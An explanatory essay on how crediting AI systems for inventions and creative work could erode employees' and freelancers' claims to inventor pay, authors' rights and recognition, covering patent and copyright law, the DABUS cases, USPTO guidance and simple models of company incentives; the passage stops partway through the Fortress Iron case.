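# How crediting AI systems for creative work could shift economic rights away from workers

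## What employed and freelance creators are owed for their work

Engineers, writers, composers, designers and other people who create for a living rarely own what they make, because most of them work for an employer or client who gets the rights by law or by contract. Creators often keep smaller claims, such as extra pay for an invention, a right to have their name on the work, a further payment when a broadcaster repeats a film, or a better chance of promotion. Many of these claims depend on credit, meaning any statement of who made a work or invention, whether legal (the inventor named on a patent) or informal (a manager's report, a press release). Companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for some of the same work, and it is unclear what happens to creators' claims when a company credits the AI.

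In September 2019, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents, copyright and related rights, held a conference on AI in Geneva. Fischer's *Report on "WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence"* describes a car chassis that an AI system at the German company Siemens had developed, and whose construction human engineers had difficulty explaining. Fischer lists three candidates to be named as inventor: the person who supervised the system, the system itself, or the company.

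Suppose an engineer at a carmaker uses an AI system to design a chassis. She sets the load limits and target weight, runs the system overnight, discards most of the results and alters the one she keeps. The design saves the company several million euros a year. The company decides whom to name on the patent application, whom to praise in the press release and how to describe the project in her annual review. She will almost certainly not own the patent, whatever the company decides. But being recognized as the inventor supports a legal claim to extra pay in Germany, and in any country she can cite it in a salary negotiation or job interview. If the company says the AI designed the chassis, both her legal claim and her bargaining position are weaker.

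### Making, credit, ownership and pay

Who or what made a design is a question of fact. In US patent law, that question turns on conception, which means forming a definite and complete idea of the invention in the mind. Under the US patent office's current guidance, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the inventor needs "a particular solution to the problem at hand", and a general goal or research plan is not enough.

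A patent application can name the wrong inventor. WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/37/5)* (2026), a survey of national laws, notes that many patent offices check only that the applicant has named someone. An in-house patent counsel quoted in Managing IP's *In-house e-person inventors are beyond imagination* similarly said that in Europe the applicant asserts who the inventor is, and only a person with a better right can displace the named inventor. The counsel thought the United States was riskier because opponents there can attack a patent for naming the wrong inventor. In practice, a company therefore has considerable freedom over the inventor it names when it files, but less if someone later objects.

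Ownership is the right to exploit the work and to stop others from doing so. It can change hands many times, but the inventor stays the same. A company lawyer in Managing IP's *AI inventorship denial not surprising but is step towards change* complained that people confuse ownership with inventorship, and called ownership "much more important" because the employer, not the inventor, holds the patent. That is true for the company, but nearly the reverse is true for an employed engineer, who has already lost ownership and has only her credit as inventor left to argue from.

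Creators may be paid a wage, a share of what the owner earns, or a sum they can demand because they made the work. The link between credit and pay is loose, which goes back to a decision made in 1934. An International Labour Organization meeting in 1929 had called for the protection of employees' inventions, including fair remuneration. When governments revised the Paris Convention, the main international treaty on patents, in London in 1934, they gave inventors the right to be named in the patent. According to WIPO, they left out pay because they considered it too closely tied to the contract between employer and employee. Every country that applies the convention must therefore give inventors the right to be named, but each sets its own rules on pay. In Germany and Kenya, an inventor's promise to give up the right to be named has no legal effect, whereas the European Patent Office accepts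 a written waiver.

### What patents, copyrights and trade secrets protect

A patent protects an invention, usually a technical solution to a specific problem. Its owner can stop others from making, using or selling the invention, generally for up to twenty years. In return, the applicant must publish a description that would let a skilled person reproduce it. The invention must also be new and not obvious to such a person. The application names an inventor, who must be human almost everywhere.

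Copyright protects the original expression in a text, tune, drawing or piece of software, but not the underlying idea, which anyone can use. Protection begins when the author creates the work, with no need to apply, and generally lasts for decades after the author's death. In the European Union, a work qualifies if it is the author's own intellectual creation, which lawyers generally take to mean that the author must be a person.

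A trade secret is valuable information that a company keeps confidential, such as a recipe or the settings of a production process. It isn't registered, has no fixed term and doesn't name a creator. Protection ends when the secret gets out, and the company has no claim against a competitor who works out the same thing independently. Secrecy suits AI output because no creator has to be named, and company counsel told Managing IP that refusing to accept AI inventors could push businesses towards it. It would protect a chassis poorly, since any rival can buy the car and measure it.

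### How the rights reach the employer or client

According to WIPO, the vast majority of inventions come from companies and public institutions, and an older WIPO paper put employees' share of patent applications in industrialized countries at over 80%. Employers acquire the rights to these inventions in different ways. In Germany, an invention made on the job first belongs to the employee, and the employer acquires it automatically unless it releases the invention within four months of the employee's report. In France, the invention belongs to the employer from the start if the contract gave the employee the task of inventing. In the US, patent rights always belong first to the inventor, who transfers them by contract. If the contract doesn't cover ownership, a person hired to make a particular invention must still transfer the rights to the employer. Other employees keep theirs, and an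 employer that contributed working time or equipment gets only a "shop right", a licence to use the invention without paying.

Who owns the copyright in an employee's work depends on the country. *Risks to Employees' Intellectual Property Rights Posed by Artificial Intelligence* (Birštonas, 2023) contrasts the United States and Britain, where the employer normally holds the copyright from the start, with continental European countries, where the employer often needs an agreement or gets only the rights its business requires. Software is an exception. Across the European Union, the employer alone may exercise all economic rights in a program that an employee writes as part of the job, unless the contract says otherwise.

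Freelancers start with stronger default rights than employees but have fewer guarantees. Under Chinese law, the right to patent a commissioned invention belongs to whoever made it unless the contract says otherwise, which it very often does. According to *Employee Inventions in Japan and Germany* (Kau, 2016), the German act on employees' inventions doesn't cover freelancers or managers, so they have no claim to inventor pay under it. A freelancer who has signed nothing can still be in a strong position in the United States, where each joint inventor is presumed to own an undivided share of the whole patent, however small their contribution, and may license the patent to others without sharing the proceeds. For that freelancer, being credited as an inventor is nearly the same as owning a share, so leaving their name off the patent takes away both.

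### Four claims that can outlast ownership

Inventor remuneration is payment beyond salary that some countries' laws give an employee for an invention made on the job. The best-known example is from Japan. Bouvet and Timmann report in *Employee compensation for inventions* that a court there awarded the inventor of the blue light-emitting diode 20 billion yen, then over £100 million, though a later settlement replaced that award. The reason for paying a salaried inventor extra is open to dispute. The older WIPO paper treats an employee's invention partly as the product of work, which belongs to the employer and which the wage has already paid for. But the invention is also the source of a legal monopoly, which ordinary work does not give the employer, and on this view the extra payment is for that monopoly.

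Authors' rights are a second claim. They include personal, or moral, rights, such as the right to be named, and in some countries economic rights that the employer never fully acquires. According to Birštonas, when a Lithuanian publisher employs an illustrator, the rights in her drawings pass to the publisher for five years and then return to her, unless the two have agreed otherwise. If the publisher wants the drawings for longer, it has to bargain with her. Employees in France have a similar position from the first day, because an employment contract does not in itself transfer the copyright. Neither rule sets a payment, but both give creators bargaining power, whose value depends on whether the employer still needs the work.

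Other payments are owed only under a contract and depend on who is credited. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, has an agreement with American film studios that provides for residuals, which are further payments when a studio reuses a film, for instance on television. Residuals go to the writers who receive screen credit. Someone who spent months on a script but is not credited can keep the fee for the writing and still get no residuals. Because the credit itself is a condition of payment, this is the most direct of the four links between credit and money.

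Reputation is the weakest of creators' claims in law, but for many people it may matter most over a career. A packaging designer whose manager names her as the author of a successful design is more likely to get the next large account, a raise, or an offer from a competitor. Nobody owes her any of these, and little prevents the company from crediting its software instead. The company has no patent office to satisfy and usually no union agreement to breach, and one sentence in a performance review can be enough to shift the credit.

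### AI-assisted and AI-generated work

Whether a creator can make the first two claims depends on what they contributed. Work is AI-assisted if a person made it with the help of an AI system and their own creative contribution is still identifiable. It is AI-generated if no human contributed anything that the law counts as inventive or creative. WIPO's *Intellectual Property policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines the terms slightly differently. It uses "AI-generated" for output made without human intervention and "AI-assisted" for output made with material human intervention or direction, but does not specify how much input is material. The difference between these definitions matters because a person can intervene a great deal, by typing instructions or running routine tests, without contributing anything that would make them an inventor or author.

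The later WIPO survey handles this better by setting out five degrees of human and machine involvement. The last column of the table follows from the rule that only people can be inventors.

| Degree of involvement | What happens | Does a person have an inventor's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | One or more people conceive the invention | Yes |
| Human, assisted by AI | The AI gathers data on existing cancer drugs, say, and a person devises a new one | Yes |
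| Human and AI jointly | Both contribute substantially to the conception | Uncertain; it depends on whether the human part is enough by itself |
| AI, assisted by human | The AI conceives the invention and a person carries out routine experiments | No |
| AI only | The AI acts without even a human instruction to start | No |

The chassis engineer could belong in the second, third or fourth row, and the records of her work may not show which. She has a good claim if her alterations solved the problem, but she may have none if she only picked the lightest of forty finished designs.

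Birštonas considers what the fourth and fifth rows would mean for employees. Inventor pay and authors' rights go only to an inventor or an author, so the law must first decide who, if anyone, gets the rights in AI-generated work. Birštonas considers four possibilities: nobody, the AI, the company, or the employee who worked with the AI. The employee has a claim only in the last case. That option would preserve the present guarantees, but only through a legal fiction, because the employee did not create the work. Birštonas says one possible model is a British rule that gives the rights in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements needed to create it, but doubts that the rule would fit continental law.

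This argument rests on the structure of the rules, with no data on what anybody has lost. It also expressly leaves out AI-assisted work, which is a large omission because creators keep their claims wherever their contribution can be traced. Companies that describe AI-assisted work as AI-generated are as much a danger to workers as any change to the law. Simone (2020), in *Questioning the AI-Generated/AI-Assisted Distinction*, made a related point, asking WIPO to give more attention to how rights in AI-assisted output are allocated so that the people behind the machines are not overlooked.

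The distinction between human and AI work also determines what the company can protect. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), work made with AI assistance can still be protected by copyright, but purely AI-generated material cannot, and with current technology prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author of the output. A publisher that calls a cover illustration AI-generated to avoid owing the illustrator anything may therefore be unable to stop others from copying it. Birštonas expects companies to respond to this rule by falsely claiming that people made AI-generated work. The worker then gets credit, perhaps more than she earned, because the company needs to name a human author.

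### Pay by contract and pay by law

The economic consequences of losing credit differ by country. Takenaka contrasts Germany, where an agreement that cuts into an employee's rights under the inventions act is void, with the United States, where freedom of contract governs. Harhoff and Hoisl, in *Institutionalized Incentives for Ingenuity*, count Germany among the few countries where fairly precise legal rules help determine what inventors get. Rantanen (2021) found that employers in China, Italy and Japan also have to compensate inventors, that employers in Britain and Singapore usually pay nothing, and that in the United States compensation depends on the contract. An American engineer who loses the credit for a chassis therefore loses the reputation and any bonus her contract attached to it, while a German engineer may also lose a statutory claim.

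For authors, the division is roughly between common-law countries, such as the United States and Britain, and the civil-law countries of continental Europe. Birštonas extends this division to inventions and writes that employees in common-law countries get no additional statutory rights. That claim is too strong, because Bouvet and Timmann discuss compensation provisions in the UK Patents Act, though few inventors have benefited from them. A contract can also sometimes override a statutory right. In a Polish case described in JD Supra's *Inventor Remuneration And What it Means for Companies in the Global Marketplace*, an employee agreed to a lump sum of 30,000 zloty for an invention that later earned substantial profits. The appeal court held that the agreed sum took the transaction outside the statutory scheme, and the inventor got nothing more.

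## When a company gains or loses by crediting an AI

A company that credits an AI system instead of an employee may avoid paying what it would have owed her as the inventor, and may also get some publicity. But it risks losing the patent, because most countries require an inventor to be a person. The following sum combines these effects to compare crediting the AI with naming the employee. It is a simplification, not an established formula from law or economics.

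Net gain = pay avoided + publicity value − (probability of losing protection × value of protection) − expected cost of disputes

The value of protection is the extra profit from keeping competitors out, which is usually less than the whole profit from the invention. *Zur Vergütung von Arbeitnehmererfindungen als ökonomisches Allokationsproblem* (Follert, 2018), a game-theoretic study of German inventor pay, values an invention by adding up the employer's expected yearly surplus from it, discounted to the present. The same method works for protection alone. An extra profit of €650,000 a year for ten years, discounted at 5%, is worth about €5 million today. The probability of losing protection covers only the risk that crediting the AI adds, since any patent can fail for other reasons.

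Suppose the patent on the engineer's chassis is worth that €5 million and her inventor pay would be €250,000. If we ignore publicity and disputes, the company can expect to gain by crediting the AI as sole inventor only if the chance of losing the patent is below 5%. At 10%, it would save €250,000 but lose an expected €500,000.

The break-even point is inventor pay divided by the value of protection. If pay is proportional to the invention's value, the company has no more reason to credit the AI for a very valuable invention than for a modest one. If the inventor gets a fixed bonus, the break-even point falls as the invention becomes more valuable. With a €5,000 bonus on the same patent, it would be 0.1%. Employers therefore have the most to gain from denying employees credit in countries where inventor pay is most generous.

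### How likely the company is to lose the patent

If the company names only the AI on the patent application, the chance of losing protection is close to 100% in most countries, because patent offices and courts have rejected AI inventors. In the example, the company would lose €4.75 million overall. The 5% threshold matters when the company names a person on the application, perhaps the head of department, but credits the AI in internal reports and when the engineer asks for her pay.

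The patent office will probably not notice. The danger, particularly in the United States, is that a competitor later accused of infringement will look for a way to attack the patent. A memo crediting the AI with the chassis design would help that competitor as much as it would help the company against its engineer.

Kim and Block (2026), in *The Hidden Trap in AI Innovation*, describe a laboratory platform that proposes experiments, runs them, analyzes the results and repeats the process until it finds an enzyme mutation that raises activity twenty-fold. They see the risk as being unable to prove what a human invented, rather than the use of AI itself. If they are right, a company that has consistently credited such work to the AI has damaged its own evidence of human invention.

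The cost can also arise without a lawsuit. Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that uncertainty about who made an AI-assisted invention is a separate risk that should lower the invention's valuation. If a buyer took 6% off the price of the chassis patent for this reason, the seller would lose €300,000, more than it saved in inventor pay.

On the same figures, the company has a much stronger incentive to hide the AI's role. Suppose the AI designed the chassis by itself, so that nobody has a valid claim to be the inventor. The company would get no patent if it told the truth, but it could falsely name the engineer, pay her €250,000 and hold a patent worth €5 million for as long as nobody found out. Ignoring penalties and legal costs, the company can expect to profit from this unless the chance of exposure is above 95%. The payment also gives the engineer, who is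 best placed to expose the company, a reason to keep quiet.

### Publicity and disputes

Publicity worth €100,000 would raise the break-even point in the original example from 5% to 7%. Disputes lower it. If the engineer has a one-in-four chance of winning her pay anyway, the company should expect to pay €62,500 of it. Another €37,500 in expected legal costs brings the total to €100,000 and lowers the break-even point from 5% to 3%.

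Follert gives several reasons for a German employer to offer acceptable pay. An employee who rejects the offer can go to the arbitration board at the patent office or to court, which means paying lawyers and experts. Follert also assumes that a dispute delays the patent and gives a competitor time to file first. That seems doubtful under current German law, because the employer acquires the invention automatically and can file while pay is still in dispute.

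Follert's other point, that colleagues watch how the company treats an inventor, is more persuasive. If the company regularly offers too little, they have less reason to make an effort, and those who do invent something may go to arbitration sooner. A company that credits its AI to avoid one payment may therefore face costs in later cases that don't involve AI.

### Keeping the invention secret

The human-inventor rule matters to a company only if it wants a patent instead of relying on secrecy. Birštonas expects trade secrets and contracts to protect AI output where the law otherwise doesn't. *Separating AI Signal from Noise*, which advises the university offices that license research, recommends finding out what the AI actually did before choosing between secrecy and a patent.

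A company that chooses secrecy gives up the patent but keeps some protection. In the example, it gains only if the secret is worth more than €4.75 million, or 95% of the value of the patent. A process that runs inside a factory might be worth that much as a secret. If it were worth €4.9 million, the company would lose €100,000 of protection, save €250,000 in pay and gain €150,000 overall. The chassis would be worth far less as a secret because competitors can buy the car and examine it. If secrecy gave the company only a short head start worth €500,000, it would lose €4.5 million of protection to save the same €250,000.

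Even then, the engineer can claim her pay if the law ties it to making an invention rather than to holding a patent. But because the invention is secret, no public document names an inventor, so she has to prove her contribution from the company's own records.

The engineer also knows the secret, and an engineer who has received neither pay nor credit has more reason to leave. *The Assignment of Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues, 2025) cites Kim and Marschke's finding that companies worried about inventors taking their know-how elsewhere rely less on secrecy and more on patents. Secrecy is therefore a better way around the rule when a departing employee could not easily reproduce the invention, for instance because it depends on large amounts of the company's data.

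### Four possible owners of AI-generated work

The calculation would be very different if the law gave someone rights in AI-generated inventions. The table applies the chassis figures to the four possible recipients Birštonas considers, again leaving out publicity and disputes.

| Who gets the rights | Company's gain from crediting the AI | Engineer's claim to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Loses €4.75 million, or less if secrecy works | None |
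| The AI, with the rights passing to the company | Gains €250,000 | None |
| The employer directly | Gains €250,000 | None |
| The employee who worked with the AI | Nothing | Kept |

The argument for giving the rights to nobody is that patents and copyright exist to encourage people to create, and a machine can work around the clock without encouragement. If nobody held the rights, the public could freely use a rapidly growing supply of inventions and creative work. But employees' extra pay comes from the employer's exclusive rights, so employees would lose that pay if the employer had no such rights.

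Supporters of AI inventorship, most prominently the legal scholar Ryan Abbott, object that naming a person as the inventor would be a fiction when the machine made the creative decisions. According to Birštonas, they want the patent rights to pass immediately to a company, leaving the employee with nothing.

Giving the rights directly to the employer has the same effect on the employee, and Birštonas thinks many countries could do it with little or no new legislation. The justification is that companies need an incentive to invest in AI, even if the AI needs none to create. Creative employees would lose their special position and be treated like factory workers, who normally get a wage but no rights to what they produce.

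Whether the company is the AI's developer or its user makes no difference for Birštonas's argument, because the employee loses either way. But the difference is crucial for the carmaker. If the patent went to the software company that developed the AI, the carmaker would gain by crediting the AI only if its licence already gave it the rights to the results.

The last option is to treat employees as the inventors if they worked directly with the AI, for example by formulating its task. The rights would then pass to the employer as they do now, and the employee would keep her claim to pay. The obstacle is that this requires a legal fiction. Birštonas assumes that the AI produced the result autonomously, so the employee made no creative decision and is not an inventor or author under existing law. The British rule on computer-generated works avoids this problem because it requires no creativity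 from the person who made the arrangements for the work.

Birštonas concludes that employees will most likely be worse off. This follows for AI-generated work, but the analysis excludes AI-assisted work, where most disputes would probably arise because an employee has a plausible claim only if she contributed something creative. The chassis engineer, for example, can point to her own changes.

### Partial credit

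In AI-assisted work, the company can credit both the engineer and the AI, which shrinks her claim rather than removing it, as full credit to the AI would. The company can name her on the patent and still argue that the AI, which it supplied and paid for, did much of the work. In Germany, that argument would concern the share factor, the percentage of the invention's value that goes to the employee side.

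Suppose the argument reduces her pay from €250,000 to €150,000. Because the patent still names a person who did contribute, the added risk of losing it might be only 0.5%, an expected cost of €25,000. The company gains €75,000, whereas naming the AI alone would have cost it €4.75 million. Companies that want to save on inventor pay are therefore more likely to play down an employee's contribution than to deny it. This saves money only where pay depends on the size of the contribution, not where every named inventor gets the same bonus.

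Game theory gives another way to think about how far the claim should shrink. Follert compares an employee invention to a game in which one player owns a left glove, the other owns a right glove, and only a pair has value. The employee has the idea, the employer has the equipment and the right to patent, and neither can create value alone. One standard solution, the Shapley value, gives each player the average of what they add across every order in which the players could join. The engineer adds nothing if she joins first and the full €5 million if she joins second, so her share is half, or €2.5 million. This is a theoretical benchmark for a fair split, and it is far above the pay in the example.

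Follert doesn't discuss AI, but the formula shows how AI could change the engineer's share. Suppose the employer's AI could have produced a chassis worth €3 million without her. She would then add €2 million if she joined second, and her share would fall to €1 million. If the AI could have produced the whole design, her share would be zero. Her share depends on how well the company would have managed without her, not on how much of the work the AI did. An AI might generate thousands of designs and still be of little use without someone who can recognize the one that can be manufactured.

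These amounts are hard to establish in practice. Follert recommends an equal split, especially when nobody can separate the two sides' contributions. This recommendation is a useful answer to an employer who says the engineer should get very little because the AI's role is too hard to measure.

### What inventor pay is for

Whether employees should keep their claims depends partly on why the law requires or the employer offers extra pay. Economists discuss three main purposes for this pay, and AI affects them differently.

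One purpose of paying employees extra for inventions is to encourage effort. An employer can't easily tell whether a researcher is thinking hard about a problem, so a fixed salary gives the researcher little financial reason to try. Kirstein and Will (2004), in *Efficient Compensation for Employees' Inventions*, model this situation and find that the only efficient scheme is a bonus that depends on the project's value. By that standard, the German law of the time created the wrong incentives, and the reforms then under discussion would have too. Bair, in *Innovation Inc*, argues that most innovation scholars are almost certainly wrong to assume that companies offer good incentives without any law, because companies treat their employees so differently that they can't all have found the best approach.

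Rewarding effort still makes sense when an AI contributes, as long as human effort affects the result. If the chassis engineer had been careless in choosing and altering the design, the car might have been heavier or less safe. A bonus tied to the project's value would reward her care whether or not she counted as the inventor. Legal claims to inventor pay are less suitable because they depend on having conceived the invention. An engineer who skilfully selects a finished design from thousands may deserve a bonus on economic grounds but have no legal right to one.

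Extra pay can also encourage employees to tell their employer what they have invented. For this reason, the Bayh-Dole Act requires US universities to share licensing royalties with inventors. Even so, *Beyond Einstein and Edison* (Carter-Johnson, 2014) describes researchers' low rate of disclosure as a frequent bottleneck in bringing university inventions to market.

An AI system on the company's servers can log every design it produces, which makes it harder for an engineer to keep an invention to herself. But the log may not show which design is valuable, or whether the crucial change came from her or the software. The company needs her honest account of both to get a valid patent. If she expects to lose her pay whenever she mentions the AI, she will be tempted to leave it out, and the company may end up with a patent it can't defend.

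The remaining purpose concerns bargaining over rights. Nobody can describe an invention in a contract before it exists, so employer and employee have to divide some of the gains afterwards, when either may be able to exploit the other. *The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) shows how ownership in such cases can affect how often innovations occur and how large they are. Its theory also explains common features of research employment, including the employer's claim to inventions it hired someone to make, shop rights, and "trailer clauses", which extend the employer's claim to inventions made after an employee leaves.

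In *The management of innovation*, Kusterer and Schmitz (2017) tested the theory in a laboratory with 576 participants. Some played a research unit and others played its customer, and both could invest to make an innovation more likely before bargaining over the revenue. As the theory predicts, ownership affected the investments and how the participants divided the revenue.

Evidence from real employers supports this. In 2004, a Texas appeal court decided that Evan Brown's idea for a software program belonged to his employer, Alcatel, although Brown said he had developed it in his own time and without company resources. The ruling influenced courts elsewhere, but nine states had laws protecting such inventions. Using data on more than 180,000 people, Armstrong and colleagues compared inventors in those states with inventors in the others, excluding Texas. After the ruling, inventors without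 this protection were 16% less likely to change employers within five years. Their patents also drew on earlier work from a wider range of organizations, which suggests that employers became more willing to support research that was useful outside the company. Weakening employees' rights can therefore benefit innovation while leaving employees with fewer options. However, the ruling did not change who got credit for inventions, and an inventor who also loses the credit has less to show another employer.

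Another argument for employer ownership is that inventions come from teams. Estreicher and Yost (2016), in *University IP*, make this case for universities, which supply the equipment and coordinate the professors, students and postdoctoral researchers. An AI system strengthens the argument because it is one more resource that the employer provides. But the argument supports giving the employer the patent, and has little bearing on whether the engineer should be paid for her part.

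How much she can demand depends on what happens if she refuses. Follert also models the negotiation as a series of alternating offers. The employer goes first, and delay reduces the value of the deal to both sides. The employer's share is (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ and δ₂ are what the employer and the employee would accept now in place of €1 in the next round. If both figures are €0.95, the employer gets about 51%. If the employer is less patient and would accept €0.90, its share drops to about 34%. The employee can hold out because she can take the case to arbitration, but she has no case if the company establishes that the AI alone made the invention.

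The human-inventor rule, by contrast, can give workers bargaining power. A company can't get a valid patent unless a person contributed to the conception, so it needs the engineer who made that contribution even if the AI did most of the technical work. Her position is weaker if the company could easily have given the task to a colleague, but it would have had to do so before she solved the problem.

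## Who can be named as inventor when an AI did much of the work

Most of the case law on AI inventors comes from patent applications by Stephen Thaler, the founder of the American company Imagination Engines. Thaler built an AI system called DABUS and said it had devised a food container and a flashing light for attracting attention. He applied for patents in many countries, naming DABUS as the inventor and claiming the rights for himself because he owned the machine. Ryan Abbott, the legal scholar who favours AI inventorship, led the legal team in these cases.

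Stephen Thaler's attempts to have his AI system, DABUS, named as an inventor on patents have had little success. South Africa, which registers patents without examining their substance, granted him one in 2021. An Australian judge ruled for Thaler the same year, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2022. Courts in the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan have refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, although the German court let the application proceed with Thaler named instead.

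### What the courts decided about DABUS

US law defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. The Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held in 2022 that "individual" means a human being. According to Mallesons' *DABUS dismissed again!*, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 24 April 2023. The Federal Circuit based its ruling on the statute's wording, not the Constitution, so Congress could change the rule. The court also left open when a person who invents with an AI's help can patent the result, which is the more important question for most employees.

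Britain's Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Thaler's case in December 2023. Insurance Journal (2023) quotes the judges as saying that "DABUS is not a person at all". They said the case did not concern whether advances made by an autonomous machine are patentable. They also held that owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to patents on its output. But they remarked that the outcome might well have been different if he had named himself as the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool, an approach that companies could take in their own applications.

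Japan's Intellectual Property High Court (2025) reached the same result from the structure of the Patent Act. Only two provisions of the Act determine who first holds the right to a patent. One gives it to the person who makes the invention, and the other lets an employer hold it from the start when an employee invents something on the job. Both are written for human inventors. The Act's wording also implies a human inventor, because it requires either a personal name (*shimei*) or an organization's name (*meishō*) for the applicant, but only a *shimei* for the inventor.

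Thaler also argued in Japan that he owned DABUS's output as "fruits", the legal term for what property produces, such as apples from an orchard. AIPPI's *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* explains that the court rejected this because DABUS was not a tangible thing he could possess and own. SOFTIC, a Japanese foundation concerned with software and law, reports that the country's Supreme Court dismissed his final appeal on 4 March 2026.

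In China, examination guidelines expressly require inventors to be people, and ip fray's *China's top court reinforces human-inventor rule* reports that the country's highest court has since taken the same position. Thaler's own challenge in Beijing was still pending when that report appeared.

### How much a person must contribute in Germany

Thaler had more success in Germany, where he offered, as an alternative to naming DABUS, to name himself with a note that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. The Federal Court of Justice accepted that version in June 2024. An inventor must still be a person, but the judges thought that a suitable person would always exist. They said, in Mondaq's translation, that no current system searches for technical solutions "without any human preparation or influence".

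The court did not say how much human influence is enough. Making or owning the system might be enough, or the law might require something closer to the invention, such as special programming or training, starting the search, or checking and selecting from the results. The court saw no need to choose, saying that judges could in any case identify a human contribution and base inventor status on it.

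Daria Kim (2025), in *The Illusory Standard of Significant Human Contribution to AI-Assisted Inventions*, objects that this decision comes close to saying that any human can be named as inventor. She argues that the court accepted Thaler's note about DABUS as a matter of form but ignored its implication that he might not be the inventor. The court kept the principle that an inventor must have made a sufficient contribution, while allowing a designation that may be a legal fiction. Kim reads the decision as putting the patentability of AI-assisted inventions ahead of the idea that people must earn the title of inventor.

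The court can reply that it was deciding whether the form was acceptable. Nobody else claimed to have invented Thaler's food container. If two colleagues both claimed an invention, a court would have to compare what each did and could hardly avoid setting a standard. Kim's criticism is therefore strongest, as she suggests, where nobody has a reason to object.

The German approach both helps and hurts employees. The chassis engineer set the task, ran the system, selected a design and altered it, which covers several things on the court's list. Her claim would therefore be stronger than under a rule that depended on whether she or the AI had the decisive idea. But the list may also cover the specialist who trained the system and the managing director who ordered the search. The less a person has to do to count as an inventor, the more people the company can choose from. The German act on employees'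 inventions covers managers who are employees but not managing directors or board members, so the company could name one of those without owing statutory inventor pay. The engineer would then have to prove that she was an inventor too, without a settled standard for doing so.

### The American test

In the United States, deciding who can be named as inventor starts with the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what it covers. To conceive an invention, a person must have known every feature in a claim. Under the USPTO guidance of November 2025, the idea must have been so clear in her mind that building the invention would take only ordinary skill, without extensive research or experiments. She must also be able to describe it in detail, because otherwise she can't prove that she had it in mind.

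Jorge Goldstein and David Holman, two American patent lawyers, reviewed how this test has worked among human researchers. An inventor doesn't have to know that the idea will succeed. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome conceived the use of the drug AZT against HIV before anyone knew whether it would help patients, and the government researchers who later confirmed its effect did not become co-inventors. But someone who only proposes a problem has not conceived the solution.

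Two cases bear closely on people who choose among an AI's proposals. In *MacMillan v. Moffett*, a researcher screened compounds and was the first to confirm that one was active, but he was not its inventor because someone else had already conceived the structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai*, nobody had conceived the active compound beforehand, and the researcher who identified it among several was the inventor. Suppose a chassis engineer recognized the one workable design among forty proposed by an AI. If an AI can't conceive anything in the legal sense, nobody had conceived the design before her, and she resembles the researcher in *Bergendahl*. If a court treats the AI's output like a colleague's, she resembles the researcher in *MacMillan*.

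The patent office has changed its approach to such cases. Its guidance of February 2024 required each named person to have made a "significant contribution" to the conception, as LML, a law and life-sciences centre at Cambridge University, explains. The office took the standard from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 decision about joint inventors. Under *Pannu*, a joint inventor must

- contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or to putting it into practice;
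- make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the full invention;
- do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

Courts had used this test to distinguish co-inventors from helpers. Applying it to one engineer working with a machine meant judging her contribution much as if the machine were a colleague.

The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. It now treats AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment, software or a research database. An AI system may supply ideas, as a book or a conversation may, without becoming a co-inventor. The *Pannu* test applies only to people, and only when at least two of them worked on the invention. A person working alone with an AI must meet the ordinary test of conception.

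Commentators generally see the USPTO's new guidance as more generous than the 2024 version. Mondaq's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions* suggests that a team member who interprets ambiguous AI results and decides which direction to pursue may now qualify, even if the 2024 approach would have excluded that person. But the new wording could also make it harder for an engineer working alone to qualify. In 2024 she needed to have made a significant contribution, whereas now she needs to have had the complete idea. It is unclear whether she meets that standard by reading and understanding a design the AI has finished, since she would not be the inventor if a colleague had handed her the same design.

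The AI can also still weaken a team member's claim after the change. *Pannu* compares each person's part with the full invention, including whatever the AI supplied. An engineer's improvement to one joint of the chassis might look insignificant beside the rest, even though the office will not credit the rest to the machine.

### Naming someone who did not invent

A company that names an AI as an inventor in a US patent application will have its claims rejected. If it names people instead, the patent office generally presumes that they are the real inventors. This gives companies an incentive to name people falsely when they file, and leaves courts to determine in later litigation whether those people really were the inventors.

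In the United States, each inventor normally has to sign an oath or declaration, and a wilful false statement can bring a fine or up to five years in prison. That gives the engineer a personal reason to refuse if her company wants to name her as the inventor and she knows that she invented nothing. But she could rarely be sure. The definition of conception is uncertain, so she may honestly believe that choosing the best design made her the inventor, and her employer has an incentive to agree.

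The larger risk is that a competitor's lawyers will challenge who is named as inventor. In *Who Invented That?*, the law firm Crowell & Moring advises companies accused of infringement to consider wrong inventorship as a defence and to demand evidence of how the patent owner used AI. It tells patent owners to record human contributions as they happen and to make sure that each claim reflects human invention. If her employer follows this advice, an engineer could use the same record to support her own case for pay.

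Thaler argued before Japan's Intellectual Property High Court that if every application needs a person's name, more applicants will name someone who is not the inventor. He added that nobody could have such a patent cancelled because the applicant misappropriated the invention, since there would be no true inventor to complain. The court accepted that these could be problems with the existing law, but said that the legislature should consider them. A competitor might have a better chance of getting such a patent cancelled by relying on the court's main holding, that an invention an AI makes autonomously can't be patented.

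### *Fortress Iron* and the cost of a missing inventor

In April 2026 the Federal Circuit decided a case that did not involve AI but showed how serious the consequences of an incorrect list of inventors can be. Fortress Iron, which makes railings and fences, wanted to sell a vertical cable railing as a ready-made panel. Its owner had the idea, and an employee sketched the first design. When the cables in the prototype kept rotating under tension, two employees of a Chinese quality-control company, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, suggested changes that Fortress used in the final version. Fortress obtained two patents that named neither of them.

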